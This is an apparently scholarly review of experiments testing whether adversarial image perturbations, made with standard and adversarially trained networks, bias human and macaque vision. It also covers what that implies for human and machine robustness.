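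Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on L2 sizes of up to 30, which they call small because random changes of that size hardly affect people's ability to recognise a picture. For comparison, the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives the median distance between two natural images as about 132. But research on attacks typically stays at 3 or below, as they note on their project page, and people can easily see changes of size 30.

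At a size of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 made people choose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. The perturbations might just have made the pictures unrecognisable, rather than making people see a different animal, because someone guessing at random among the nine buttons would be wrong 89% of the time.

The targeted perturbations did more than make the pictures hard to recognize. People chose the targeted category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, and someone who just can't make out a picture has no reason to answer "turtle" more often when the target is a turtle. Targeted perturbations from the standard network didn't have this effect, and neither did blending the photograph with a random picture of the target category within the same budget.

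Guo and colleagues, who included two of the three researchers on this study, objected that above an L2 size of about 20 an attacker can just paste in a picture of the target. The blending comparison only partly answers this objection, because blending spreads the change over the whole image while pasting concentrates it on one object. The effect also begins well below 20, which is a better answer. The share of people choosing the targeted category passed 10% at a size of about 9, an average change of roughly 6 levels. At that size, a pasted object that differed from its background by 50 levels could cover only about 26 by 26 pixels. However, the effect at this size is modest, and the 60% figure comes from the range where the objection applies.

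Training with a larger budget did not always strengthen the effect. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 influenced people less than those from the network trained at 3. Training at 10 also produced strong targeted effects, but its untargeted perturbations changed fewer answers for a given size. Networks trained with a limit on each pixel value produced significantly weaker targeted effects than those trained with an L2 limit.

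The starting picture made less difference. People chose the targeted category 51% of the time when the photographs showed the same kinds of animal but came from a different source, and 55% of the time for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. When the researchers started from random noise, the rate was 70%, although for some animals the images were often unconvincing. They also targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and people could often recognise features of both in the resulting pictures.

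The researchers compared people with a second network that had the same design and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights. This is fairer than comparing people with the attacked network, because the perturbations weren't computed directly on the second network and can't be computed directly on a person. To change the same share of answers, perturbations had to be about twice as large for people as for the second network. The gap was far wider with standard networks, where perturbations that often changed the second network's answers had almost no effect on people.

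These results came from perturbations made with a single adversarially trained network. In Elsayed and colleagues' brief-display experiment, perturbations made with ten networks raised errors by only a few percentage points, even with a higher limit on perturbation size. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but how a network was trained seems to matter much more than how many networks the attack combines.

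In follow-up experiments, Gaziv and colleagues showed pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds, and the untargeted perturbations disrupted people's answers about equally at all durations. If the perturbations worked only because a short display cuts visual processing off early, their effect should have shrunk as viewing time increased. However, the follow-up experiments didn't test longer displays or targeted perturbations.

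### Mistaken viewers or redrawn pictures?

Gaziv and colleagues scored answers against the original image's category, so some of the changed answers may correctly describe what the image showed after the perturbation.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* has the most systematic data on how often this happens within a standard limit. The research team trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack at ε = 8. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 judged these images, and the team members also rated their confidence as high or low.

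The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges named its original class, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the researchers say these images clearly depict the wrong object. In the others, the original object had become too hard to make out.

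So an attack within the usual limit can change what people see in a picture, but it usually doesn't. Of the images that fooled the network, 28% were invalid and about 11% clearly showed something else. On average, the three people still named the original class for about 64% of the 2,629 images. These shares are rough estimates from a few judges and may differ for larger images.

In a second demonstration, Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution*, attacked a network with a different kind of defence, which combines predictions from many of the network's layers and from several resolutions of the same image. At ε = 8, one perturbation changed the network's answer for a picture of a house to "road", and another changed "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed both pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, most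 people gave the network's new answers.

Two selected pictures can't show how common this is, and the short list may have made the wrong answers more tempting. Fort also warns that an earlier attack on the same type of defence measured each round's change from the previous round's perturbed image instead of the original. Each of up to 20 rounds could add up to 8 levels, so the total could reach 160. To claim that a small perturbation changed what people see, researchers need to check the limit against the original picture, as Fort did for the house and the sea.

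It's less clear how many of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures had really become pictures of a different animal. The targeted effects and the results for viewing time are what we would expect if the perturbations had added real, visible evidence for the new category. In a picture that had become one of a different animal, the added evidence is the predominant signal rather than the subordinate one, so a person who answers "turtle" is following the strongest evidence, as they would with an ordinary photograph.

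But 60% is an average, and it could include some pictures that everyone called a turtle and others that most people still saw as a dog. Participants had to choose one category after a short look, so they couldn't say that they saw a dog with something turtle-like on its back. An untimed test in which people described each picture in their own words would help separate the redrawn pictures from those that only mislead people at a glance.

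### Measured responses in macaques

Brain recordings can show whether a perturbation affects vision even when it doesn't change anyone's answer. Most of this work records from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and showed people the same pictures. They fitted a standard network, rather than an adversarially trained one, to the responses of 22 neurons and used this model to alter photographs of human faces so that the neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces. People saw each picture for at least a second without a mask. With the largest alterations, which changed pixel values by about 28 levels on average, the best version of the method made people answer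 "monkey" 64% of the time.

The neurons' responses changed less than people's answers. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using only the neurons' responses to unaltered photographs. It labelled 19% of the same altered faces as monkeys. The fitted model's alterations had less effect than it predicted, so Veerabadran and colleagues' description of the study is too favourable. For some kinds of alteration, a simple blend with a picture from the target category worked better.

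The study also tested perturbations from an ensemble of 14 standard networks, which were generally ineffective on both people and neurons. If the brain first responded as the networks did and later processing corrected that response, these perturbations should have shifted the early part of the neurons' response. The researchers found no consistent sign of such a shift, although a classifier that sorts faces into two categories could miss a small one.

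Yuan and colleagues report that the networks' threshold for changing their answer is more than 100 times lower than people's, but this ratio compares squared changes in pixel values. For human faces altered towards monkeys, the thresholds are average changes of about 1.4 pixel levels for the networks and 27 for people, a factor of about 19. Even this factor probably exaggerates the difference, because researchers can optimise an attack on a network far more thoroughly than one on a person.

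Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbations that would affect individual recording sites, each of which picks up a few nearby neurons. They measured a site's sensitivity as

sensitivity = average over x of [ max over δ of | r(x) − r(x + δ) | ] / σ

where r is the site's firing rate and σ is the standard deviation of that rate across many ordinary photographs. They could not compute the best δ for a real neuron, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to 21 sites in one monkey and attacked this model. Each day they showed the monkey the perturbed pictures, recorded the responses and refitted the model, for six days in all. Because the model remained imperfect, the measured values are lower bounds on the true sensitivity.

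The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the end of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks. Perturbations with an L2 size between 2.5 and 4 typically made a site respond as strongly to its least preferred category as to its most preferred one. At a size of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category.

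This seems hard to reconcile with how stable human recognition is. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining the responses of many neurons or by further processing. A perturbation computed for one site need not affect the others consistently, so the population's combined response could still indicate the right object. The study compared single sites with single units, so it doesn't show that monkeys' object recognition is as fragile as the response of one site.

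Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested whether subtle changes to an image could control activity at several neural sites at once. On the first day they recorded how a monkey's neurons responded to about 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to about ten sites and computed perturbations for new photographs, and on the second day they measured the effect. In one experiment they tried to raise activity at one site while leaving six others unchanged. They targeted three sites in turn, and activity at the targeted site rose by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, with only small changes at the rest.

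In experiments on three monkeys, the researchers tried to produce specific patterns of activity over ten sites. The intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes. The model predicted stronger and more precise control than the researchers measured, but it was fairly good at ranking which patterns would be easy to produce. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible based on their own inspection of the pictures, but they did not test whether the monkeys, or people, saw anything different.

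Adversarial training seems important for this kind of control. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. After fitting, both predicted macaque neurons' responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained network gave more precise control over the neurons' firing. A conference abstract from the same project, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), extends the comparison to ten networks and five macaques, and the adversarially trained networks again steered the neurons as intended.

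*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model can predict neurons well and still fail to control them. The models that fail tend to make very fine-grained changes to the image. One likely reason they still predict well is that ordinary photographs contain little fine-grained variation, so a model can be wrong about how neurons respond to it without losing accuracy on photographs.

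### Predicted responses in the human brain

There are no comparable recordings of how human neurons respond to these perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty instead used existing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans from four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in small volumes of brain tissue, each containing many neurons. They fitted networks to the activity of areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes, and then attacked those networks.

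In models based on standard networks, perturbations with an L2 size of 5 drastically shifted the predicted response, but a perturbation that worked on one model had little effect on the others. Models based on adversarially trained networks were harder to shift. Larger perturbations made with these models also worked on other models and changed the pictures in visibly meaningful ways. Perturbations computed to raise the predicted response of the face area made pictures more face-like, and those for the scene area turned people into parts of the background.

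These are predictions about the brain, and nobody scanned people while they looked at the perturbed pictures. McNeal and Ratan Murty take the standard models' sensitivity as a sign that those models differ from the brain. They assume that a change people can't see should hardly affect the brain's responses. Guo and colleagues' recordings weaken this assumption, since single sites in a macaque responded to perturbations with an L2 size of 1. Averaging over the many neurons in each scanned volume might still cancel such effects, so testing the assumption would require new scans.

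### Limits to the resemblance

Other comparisons don't support the conclusion that adversarially trained networks see the way people and monkeys do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures how closely two systems' evidence for one category over another rises and falls together from image to image. For nine adversarially trained networks, the average correlation with two areas of macaque visual cortex was 0.27, slightly lower than for standard networks. Networks with similar adversarial training had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other, so the training made them resemble one another without bringing them closer to the brain.

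Reznik and colleagues found a similar limit in people's choices. Even for pictures on which all ten viewers agreed, the four adversarially trained networks that the researchers had set against each other matched the viewers only 45% to 55% of the time. Among the 17 other networks tested, the more robust ones were no better at matching people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training only constrains a network's answers close to natural photographs. It doesn't directly teach the network where the boundaries between categories should be in the rest of image space, where the test pictures could lie.

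## Whether people override the signal or only outweigh it

When people have time to look at a photograph of a bear with a small perturbation towards "truck", they nearly always call it a bear. They may have overridden the perturbation, weakening the evidence for "truck", or that evidence may have kept its full strength and been outweighed by the evidence for "bear".

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why their perturbations fooled hurried people but generally not unhurried ones. Feedback and sideways connections in the visual cortex, which need time to act, might make unhurried people more robust. Or unhurried people might still be highly vulnerable, just not to perturbations computed on networks that lack such connections. Neither reason is strictly necessary, because people who look for longer also collect more evidence for the right answer. They may also notice the alteration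 and disregard it. "People can override it" therefore has at least four readings:

| Reading | What happens with more time | Errors in naming the picture | Bias when the picture supports neither answer | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Evidence for the original class builds up | Fade | Lasts or grows | Little |
| Suppression | Feedback in the visual system weakens the perturbation's signal | Fade | Fades within a fraction of a second | Little |
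| Discounting | The person notices the alteration and disregards it | Fade if the perturbation is visible | Fades if the perturbation is visible, probably over seconds | Large |
| Non-transfer | Slower stages of vision, which never responded to the perturbation, take over | Fade | Fades | Little |

People outweigh the signal under accumulation and override it under suppression or discounting. Under non-transfer, they have nothing to override, and a perturbation made for the slower stages of vision might still fool them however long they look.

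All four readings predict that people name pictures more accurately when they have more time, so this improvement doesn't favour any one of them over the others. Accumulation makes a different prediction from the other three when the picture supports neither answer, as when people must call an aeroplane a cat or a dog.

### How an effect can fade without getting weaker

A simple model with invented numbers shows how accumulation could work. Suppose each moment of looking adds a fixed amount of evidence for the true class over the alternative, plus random noise. The total evidence grows in proportion to viewing time t, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only as √t, because random errors partly cancel. The signal strength s, the evidence divided by that standard deviation, therefore grows as √t.

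The person answers correctly whenever the evidence and noise together favour the true class. If the perturbation cancels a tenth of the evidence at every moment, then

accuracy on the clean picture = Φ(s)

accuracy on the perturbed picture = Φ(0.9 × s)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

In a paired task where only one version contains the perturbation, the photograph's own evidence cancels. That leaves the perturbation's tenth, with √2 times the noise as before, so

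share choosing the targeted version = Φ(0.1 × s / √2)

| Signal strength s | Viewing time, relative to the first row | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, perturbed | Targeted version chosen in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 75.8% | 73.6% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 81.6% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 8 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 18 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 58.4% |

The perturbation lowers accuracy by 2.2 percentage points at a signal strength of 0.7, but by only 0.2 points at a strength of 3, a drop most experiments would miss. Yet it cancels a tenth of the evidence at every signal strength, and nothing in the model suppresses it. In the paired task, the perturbation's influence gets easier to detect over time.

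When the signal is strong, the perturbation lowers accuracy only slightly, but it causes a larger share of the errors than when the signal is weak. At a signal strength of 3, it raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.35%, so it accounts for more than half of the errors on perturbed pictures. At a signal strength of 0.7, it accounts for less than a tenth.

Real people eventually stop collecting evidence. Some of the noise also comes from the photograph itself, or from a person's own idea of what a cat looks like, and looking for longer doesn't average that out. The bias in the paired task would then level off instead of continuing to grow, but it wouldn't disappear. The table's paired rates are close to those that Veerabadran and colleagues measured with unlimited viewing, but this doesn't support the model, because the choice of one tenth was arbitrary.

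### Fast and slow answers

Elsayed and colleagues' false condition, in which both answers were wrong, provides the main evidence that thinking might weaken a perturbation's influence. The bias towards the targeted class was significant in the quickest third of answers but not in the slowest. This seems to favour suppression or discounting over accumulation.

However, the researchers measured how quickly people answered but did not control it. A perturbation that works well on people gives them a reason to choose one answer, so they probably choose sooner. Suppose people choose the targeted class 60% of the time for half of the pictures and 50% of the time for the rest, however long they take. If the effective pictures make up 70% of the quick answers and 30% of the slow ones, people will choose the targeted class in 57% of quick answers and 53% of slow ones, even though taking longer did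 not weaken the effect of any picture.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people were more confident when they answered quickly. The results for the three class pairs fit this suggestion, since people answered fastest for spiders and snakes, where the bias was strongest, and slowest for broccoli and cabbage, where it was weakest. Uncertain judgements also tended to take longer in the digit-naming data of *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, where uncertainty and response time had a rank correlation of 0.55.

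Every picture disappeared after 63 or 71 milliseconds, so slow answers came from more thought, not more viewing time. The accumulation model predicts a growing bias only while new evidence is coming in, so it has little bearing on this case.

Finally, a bias can be significant in one group of answers and not in another even if it is equally strong in both. Suppose the rates were 54% and 52%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Only the 54% rate would differ significantly from chance, but the 2-point difference between the rates would be smaller than its standard error of 2.1 points.

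When the correct answer was available, people took longer on average to respond to perturbed pictures than to clean or flipped ones in all three class pairs, though only two of the comparisons were significant. Elsayed and colleagues think the perturbation lowered people's confidence here by competing with the original class, and raised it in the false condition, where it had no correct answer to compete with. Evidence accumulation can explain both results, because a decision should take longer when the evidence conflicts and less time when the perturbation supplies missing evidence.

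### Looking for longer

After the experiment, Elsayed and colleagues emailed 13 participants a perturbed picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often called a snake. With unlimited time, people recognised the spider more reliably. But the researchers had picked this picture because so many people got it wrong, and a picture picked for an extreme result usually gives a less extreme one when tested again. The participants may also have guessed that the picture was a trick, since they had already done the experiment. Even without these problems, a single picture that becomes easier to name would fit all four readings. And at least one perturbation still has an effect when people look for a long time. It makes a cat photograph, which Elsayed and colleagues left out of the experiment, look more like a dog.

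The untimed cat-or-dog test by Veerabadran and colleagues is better evidence. They recruited 50 people online and used perturbations as large as those in the brief display. People made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7.5 points, compared with 4 to 9 points in the brief display, so the two effects could easily be the same size.

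The effects with brief and unlimited viewing are better compared in standard deviations of noise than in percentage points, because the same rise in errors reflects a larger loss of signal when errors are rare. With unlimited time, the upright perturbation raised the error rate from 8.9% to 13.5%, which corresponds to a fall in signal strength from 1.35 to 1.10 standard deviations, or about 0.24 before rounding. The average error rates for the brief display appear only in a chart, but if people made errors on 15% to 25% of the flipped pictures, a rise of 6.5 points would correspond to a fall of 0.25 to 0.19. On these rough figures, there is no sign that unlimited time weakened the perturbations' effect.

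Besides viewing time, the two experiments differed in their images and participants. The brief display used three class pairs and colleagues from the researchers' institute, while the untimed test used one pair and online participants. An error rate of 8.9% is high for telling cats from dogs without a time limit, so some of the pictures must have been hard or some of the participants careless. Still, the perturbations caused some extra errors in the untimed test, though they did not fool most people on most pictures. This qualifies Elsayed and colleagues' statement that their perturbations generally don't fool unhurried people.

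If the errors came from hidden detail, as Veerabadran and colleagues suggest, looking longer would not help much, because the detail is no longer in the picture. The accumulation model cannot distinguish hidden detail from a misleading signal, because hiding a tenth of the evidence for "cat" lowers accuracy as much as adding that amount of evidence for "dog".

To tell whether a misleading signal persists, we need a task in which hidden detail favours neither answer, such as the paired task. Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias in that task even with unlimited viewing. This rules out complete suppression, as well as the strictest version of non-transfer, in which unhurried people don't respond to these perturbations at all. But the bias could be what remains of a larger one after partial suppression. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks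 disrupted answers about equally from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Their result doesn't settle whether people partly suppress the signal, because those perturbations can change what a picture visibly shows.

### Feedback in the visual system

According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every forward connection along the visual pathway to the inferior temporal cortex has one or more sideways or backward connections running parallel to it. Processing that uses these extra connections, called recurrent processing, has enough time to act during an ordinary look at a picture. It is therefore at least anatomically plausible that people suppress the signal rather than only outweigh it.

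Kar et al. (2019) provide the most detailed evidence that recurrent processing helps recognition. They tested 88 people, two macaques and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. They picked out 266 "challenge" pictures, which monkeys recognised much better than the network, and 149 "control" pictures, on which monkeys and the network performed about equally well.

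The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex and trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the activity in each 10-millisecond window. For each picture, they measured how long after it appeared the classifier first became as accurate as the monkeys. The median was 115 milliseconds for control pictures and 145 milliseconds for challenge pictures.

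Neurons began to respond to both kinds of picture at almost the same moment, so a late start does not explain the delay. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after the researchers matched the pictures' brightness, contrast and similar properties. The delay was about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the pictures without doing a task. Whatever takes the extra time therefore seems to happen automatically, which fits suppression better than discounting, because discounting requires a decision.

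The researchers also showed a mask after 34, 67, 100, 167 or 267 milliseconds and measured how much worse the monkeys did on challenge pictures than on control pictures. The gap was largest at 67 milliseconds (a d′ difference of 0.81) and had disappeared by 267. Elsayed and colleagues showed their pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, so their masks probably interrupted processing that helps with difficult pictures.

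This is good evidence that the brain keeps improving its interpretation of a picture after the first response, but not that it removes adversarial signals. The challenge pictures included cluttered scenes, partly hidden objects and unusual views, but no adversarial perturbations. Extra processing could help with such pictures by strengthening the evidence for the right object, without reducing the evidence for any particular wrong one. For example, *Beyond core object recognition* argues that recurrent processing explains how people recognise partly hidden objects. If a perturbation hides part of a cat, the same processing might recover the hidden part without removing anything dog-like.

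Part of the delay might also come from accumulating evidence, since a difficult picture needs more of it. But accumulation alone doesn't explain why classifiers trained on the early responses failed on the later ones. That failure suggests that the neurons' code for objects changed as well as becoming clearer. AlexNet also predicted the early responses fairly well (44% of the variance that a model could explain) and the later ones poorly (under 20%). Deeper networks without feedback predicted the later responses better than AlexNet did. Kar et al. think the additional layers perform some of the computations that recurrent connections perform in the brain, so a late response doesn't by itself prove that feedback produced it.

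Later work has looked for the source of the feedback. *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2021) concludes that robust object recognition in primates requires fast recurrent processing through an area at the front of the brain. The prefrontal cortex is also involved in decisions, but processing this fast is unlikely to be a deliberate judgement that a picture looks suspicious. In people, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used recordings of electrical brain activity and fMRI to show that recurrent activity first changes responses in early visual cortex and then in an object-selective area, where it shifts them towards more complex features. Recurrent processing can therefore change how the brain represents a picture, as the suppression reading requires, but this study did not test whether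 it removes a perturbation.

The timing of these effects is another reason to distrust response times as a measure of feedback. People in Kar et al.'s experiment took only 25 milliseconds longer on challenge pictures than on control pictures. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) examines a task in which people typically took one to two seconds to click one of ten labels, and attributes much of that time to finding the label and moving the mouse. Elsayed and colleagues' participants chose between only two buttons but had more than two seconds to answer, so their slowest answers could have come long after any fast feedback had finished.

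Yuan and colleagues looked for such a correction in macaque neurons and found no consistent sign of one. But they used perturbations made with standard networks. These perturbations were generally ineffective on the neurons, unlike those made with the model they had fitted to the neurons' responses, so there may have been nothing to correct.

A perturbation might also lose most of its strength before feedback could act on it. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* suggests that the visual system resists tiny changes partly because V1, the first visual area of the cortex, does not encode very fine spatial detail. This could help explain why the perturbations bias people much less than they bias networks. But this loss of detail would weaken a perturbation equally at every viewing time, so it would not explain an influence that fades with longer viewing.

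### Brain scans of people looking at perturbed images

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, looked for traces of adversarial perturbations in people's brain activity. Fourteen people in an fMRI scanner saw 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each. The pictures were unaltered, perturbed towards "gibbon" by one of two gradient attacks, or covered in random noise. People pressed a button whenever a picture was in the same category (animate or inanimate) as the one before it.

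The researchers measured how much the brain's response to each picture differed from its response to every other, and compared the resulting table of differences with a similar table from a network. In several visual areas, people's tables for pictures with gradient-based perturbations resembled the network's table for unaltered pictures, but their tables for pictures with random noise did not. Yet people's accuracy was about the same in all conditions: 97.5% for unaltered pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two gradient-based attacks, and 99.2% for random noise. Han and colleagues suggest that a mechanism higher in the visual system may correct the perturbation's effect.

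Accumulation explains the stable accuracy equally well. In the illustrative model, a perturbation that cancels a tenth of the evidence lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 96.4% at a signal strength of 2. The measured differences are compatible with an effect of that size or with no effect. The task was also not well suited to detecting such an effect, because the perturbation pushed people towards "gibbon", which is an animal, and so towards the correct category for half of the pictures. The statistical test also seems to have treated each person's four scores as coming from different people, which made it less sensitive.

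The brain data are also hard to interpret. People's responses to the unaltered pictures did not resemble the network's, although those pictures should have been the easiest to match. The tables made from people's responses to the unaltered pictures even correlated slightly negatively with those for the altered versions. Han and colleagues say that noise in the scans makes such comparisons difficult. Each condition also had its own scanning runs, so differences between runs could look like differences between kinds of picture.

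In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) used a similar method with three people, including one of the authors. Participants saw each picture for two seconds. The perturbed photographs produced response patterns similar to those of the originals in all five visual areas tested, from V1 to an object-selective area, but images that looked like noise to people and that AlexNet classified as familiar objects did not.

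This doesn't show that the brain suppresses the perturbation or never responds to it. In every layer of AlexNet, responses to the perturbed photographs also resembled responses to the originals more than chance would predict, yet AlexNet gave the wrong class. A small difference in the responses can change the answer, and a measure of overall similarity can miss that difference. The perturbations were also a poor test of transfer to people, because the researchers made them by repeatedly adding random noise and keeping whatever raised AlexNet's probability for the wrong class. They had tried a gradient-based method but rejected it for the scanner experiment because people could hardly see the difference.

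Ordinary fMRI is too slow to separate an early response from a later correction, because blood flow changes over seconds and the delay that Kar et al. measured was about 30 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues accept that the responses they recorded probably combine forward and feedback processing. Electrical recordings with more precise timing could show whether information about the targeted class appears early and then disappears.

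### Can people ignore a perturbation if they try?

None of the experiments on human bias described above told or trained people to ignore a perturbation. Zhou and Firestone even asked some participants to guess the machine's answer, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring what influenced it.

Redgrave and Czajka's detection survey comes closest to testing the effect of a warning. Its participants knew about the perturbations in advance, but they only had to detect them, so the survey did not measure whether knowing about a perturbation weakens its influence.

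Noticing an alteration may not be enough to discount it. Someone who sees a strange texture on a photograph of a cat may not know whether it favours "dog" or "truck", so they cannot correct for it precisely. They can rely more on the animal's overall shape, which would help them name the picture. That strategy is useless in the paired task, because the shape is the same in both versions and people must choose based on the remaining difference.

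At ε = 2, most people don't notice a perturbation in a single picture, so they can't deliberately discount it. Their correct naming at that size must have another cause. At ε = 32 the perturbations are visible, but people without a time limit still made more errors with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, so being able to see a perturbation did not protect them completely. If these errors occurred because the perturbations hid detail in the pictures, however, there was no misleading signal to discount.

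An explicit warning could still help, and so could practice with feedback after each answer. Noticing a perturbation may also take longer than recognising an object. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) tested the effect of viewing time with AI-generated pictures instead of perturbed ones, assigning display times at random. The share of generated pictures that people identified less often than chance fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds, and unlimited time brought no further improvement. If noticing a perturbation is similarly slow, discounting it should take seconds, while suppression by fast feedback should be over in a few tenths of a second.

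### An experiment that would separate the readings

A better experiment would assign viewing time at random and measure naming and bias on the same scale. Each participant would see perturbed photographs of cats and photographs of aeroplanes perturbed towards "cat" or "dog", and would choose between "cat" and "dog" for every image. Each aeroplane photograph would appear in both versions across participants, so one that already looks a little like a dog could not create a bias by itself. The cat photographs would also appear unperturbed, with a flipped perturbation, and with a perturbation towards "truck", to measure how much of the damage comes from the perturbation hiding detail.

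An experiment could show each image for 60, 120, 250 or 1,000 milliseconds, followed by a mask, or for an unlimited time. For the four limited times, a tone would signal when to answer, either soon after the mask or two seconds later. That would separate the effect of looking for longer from that of thinking for longer. Half of the participants would get a warning about the alterations, with examples, and instructions to ignore them. The perturbations would have an ε of either 2 or 16.

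The aeroplanes would then be the most informative. If people only accumulate evidence, the bias should persist or grow with display time, even as errors on the cats become rare. Suppression should reduce the bias between about 60 and 250 milliseconds, with or without a warning and at both values of ε. Discounting should have little effect before about a second, then reduce the bias at ε = 16, mainly in people who were warned.

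Non-transfer also predicts that the bias fades, so testing for it would require a further comparison. The researchers would need to make some perturbations with networks that have recurrent connections and others with ordinary networks. If slower vision has weaknesses of its own, perturbations from the recurrent networks might start to influence people just as the others stop.

Failing to find such perturbations would not prove that slow vision is robust, since the networks might be poor models of it. Guo and colleagues propose a more direct approach, based on their work with macaque neurons. Researchers would fit a model to people's answers, use it to compute new perturbations, test those on people, and repeat. Testing unhurried viewers this way would target the weaknesses of slow vision itself instead of relying on transfer.

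To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the bias from 56% to 53% between two display times, the experiment would need about 4,400 answers at each, assuming all answers are independent. Veerabadran and colleagues collected about 37,000 answers in each of their paired experiments, enough for eight display times. At ε = 2, where the bias may fall only from 52% to 51%, each display time would need about 39,000. Choosing pictures that influence people strongly and then testing those on new participants would require fewer answers.

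Some useful data may already exist. Veerabadran and colleagues also ran brief, masked versions of their paired experiments, reported in the supplement, and the answers from their study are public. Their article does not compare the size of the bias between brief and unlimited viewing. Such a comparison would be imperfect, because nobody can look directly at two pictures in a fraction of a second, but a clearly larger bias in the brief version would be the first good sign that people suppress the signal.

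## What can be concluded about human and machine robustness

The experiments on people bear on a familiar argument about robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer under attack. The argument is that small perturbations fool networks but not people, so human vision must contain some protection that engineers could copy. In this argument, human vision is a working example that shows robust vision is possible.

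The statement about networks is largely true, although adversarial training weakens the effect. The statement about people is true of most small perturbations that researchers have shown them. But those perturbations were all generated using artificial networks, and nobody knows whether people would resist ones designed for the human brain. Even if people did resist them, the reason might be how people learn or what they use vision for, which engineers could not simply add to a network as a defence.

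### Transferred attacks and direct attacks

Researchers who test a network's robustness usually have its weights, so they can compute perturbations specifically for that network. People have faced only transferred attacks, which are computed on other systems. A system can resist transferred attacks and still have no defence against perturbations made for it. For example, Preetum Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network and leave others unaffected, but those other networks aren't robust, because an attacker could fool them by computing perturbations on them instead.

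Recordings from macaque neurons suggest how much an attacker gains by learning about the target. Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, refitted their model of the neurons after each day of recording. At an L2 size of 1, the perturbations changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second, while the data used to fit the model grew from about 20,000 to 100,000 samples. Random noise and blends with other pictures had much smaller effects. The researchers think this is why neuroscientists had underestimated the neurons' sensitivity.

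Attacking a person by trial and error alone would be hopeless. Suppose a perfectly aimed perturbation would shift a person's evidence by D standard deviations of the noise in their judgement. An experimenter could add random perturbations to a picture, ask each time which of two equally likely answers fits better, and average the perturbations according to the answers. In a simple linear model, the average would have about 70% of the best perturbation's effect after

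n = (π/2) × N² / D²

answers, where N is the number of values in the image. With N = 196,608 and D = 1, that is about 60 billion answers. If the experimenter already had 1,000 patterns that could be combined into an equally effective perturbation, N would be 1,000, and 1.6 million answers would be enough. That is about 40 times as many as each of the untimed paired experiments collected, which is expensive but not impossible. Better models of human vision could supply such patterns, so people's apparent resistance may shrink as the models improve.

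Perturbations influence both people and networks, but this doesn't show that the two are equally fragile. The shifts of a few percentage points in people came from tasks designed to expose weak influences. Unequal access can't fully explain the gap, because the perturbations that gave rates of 52% for people and 85.3% for a network were transferred to both.

People and models differ in a similar way when they name single pictures. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a set of images perturbed at ε = 16 to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The attack also succeeded on 45% of images against GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made relatively few errors at the same ε. The pictures and answer options differed, so these results can't be compared as a ratio, but the difference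 is in the same direction as in the paired comparisons.

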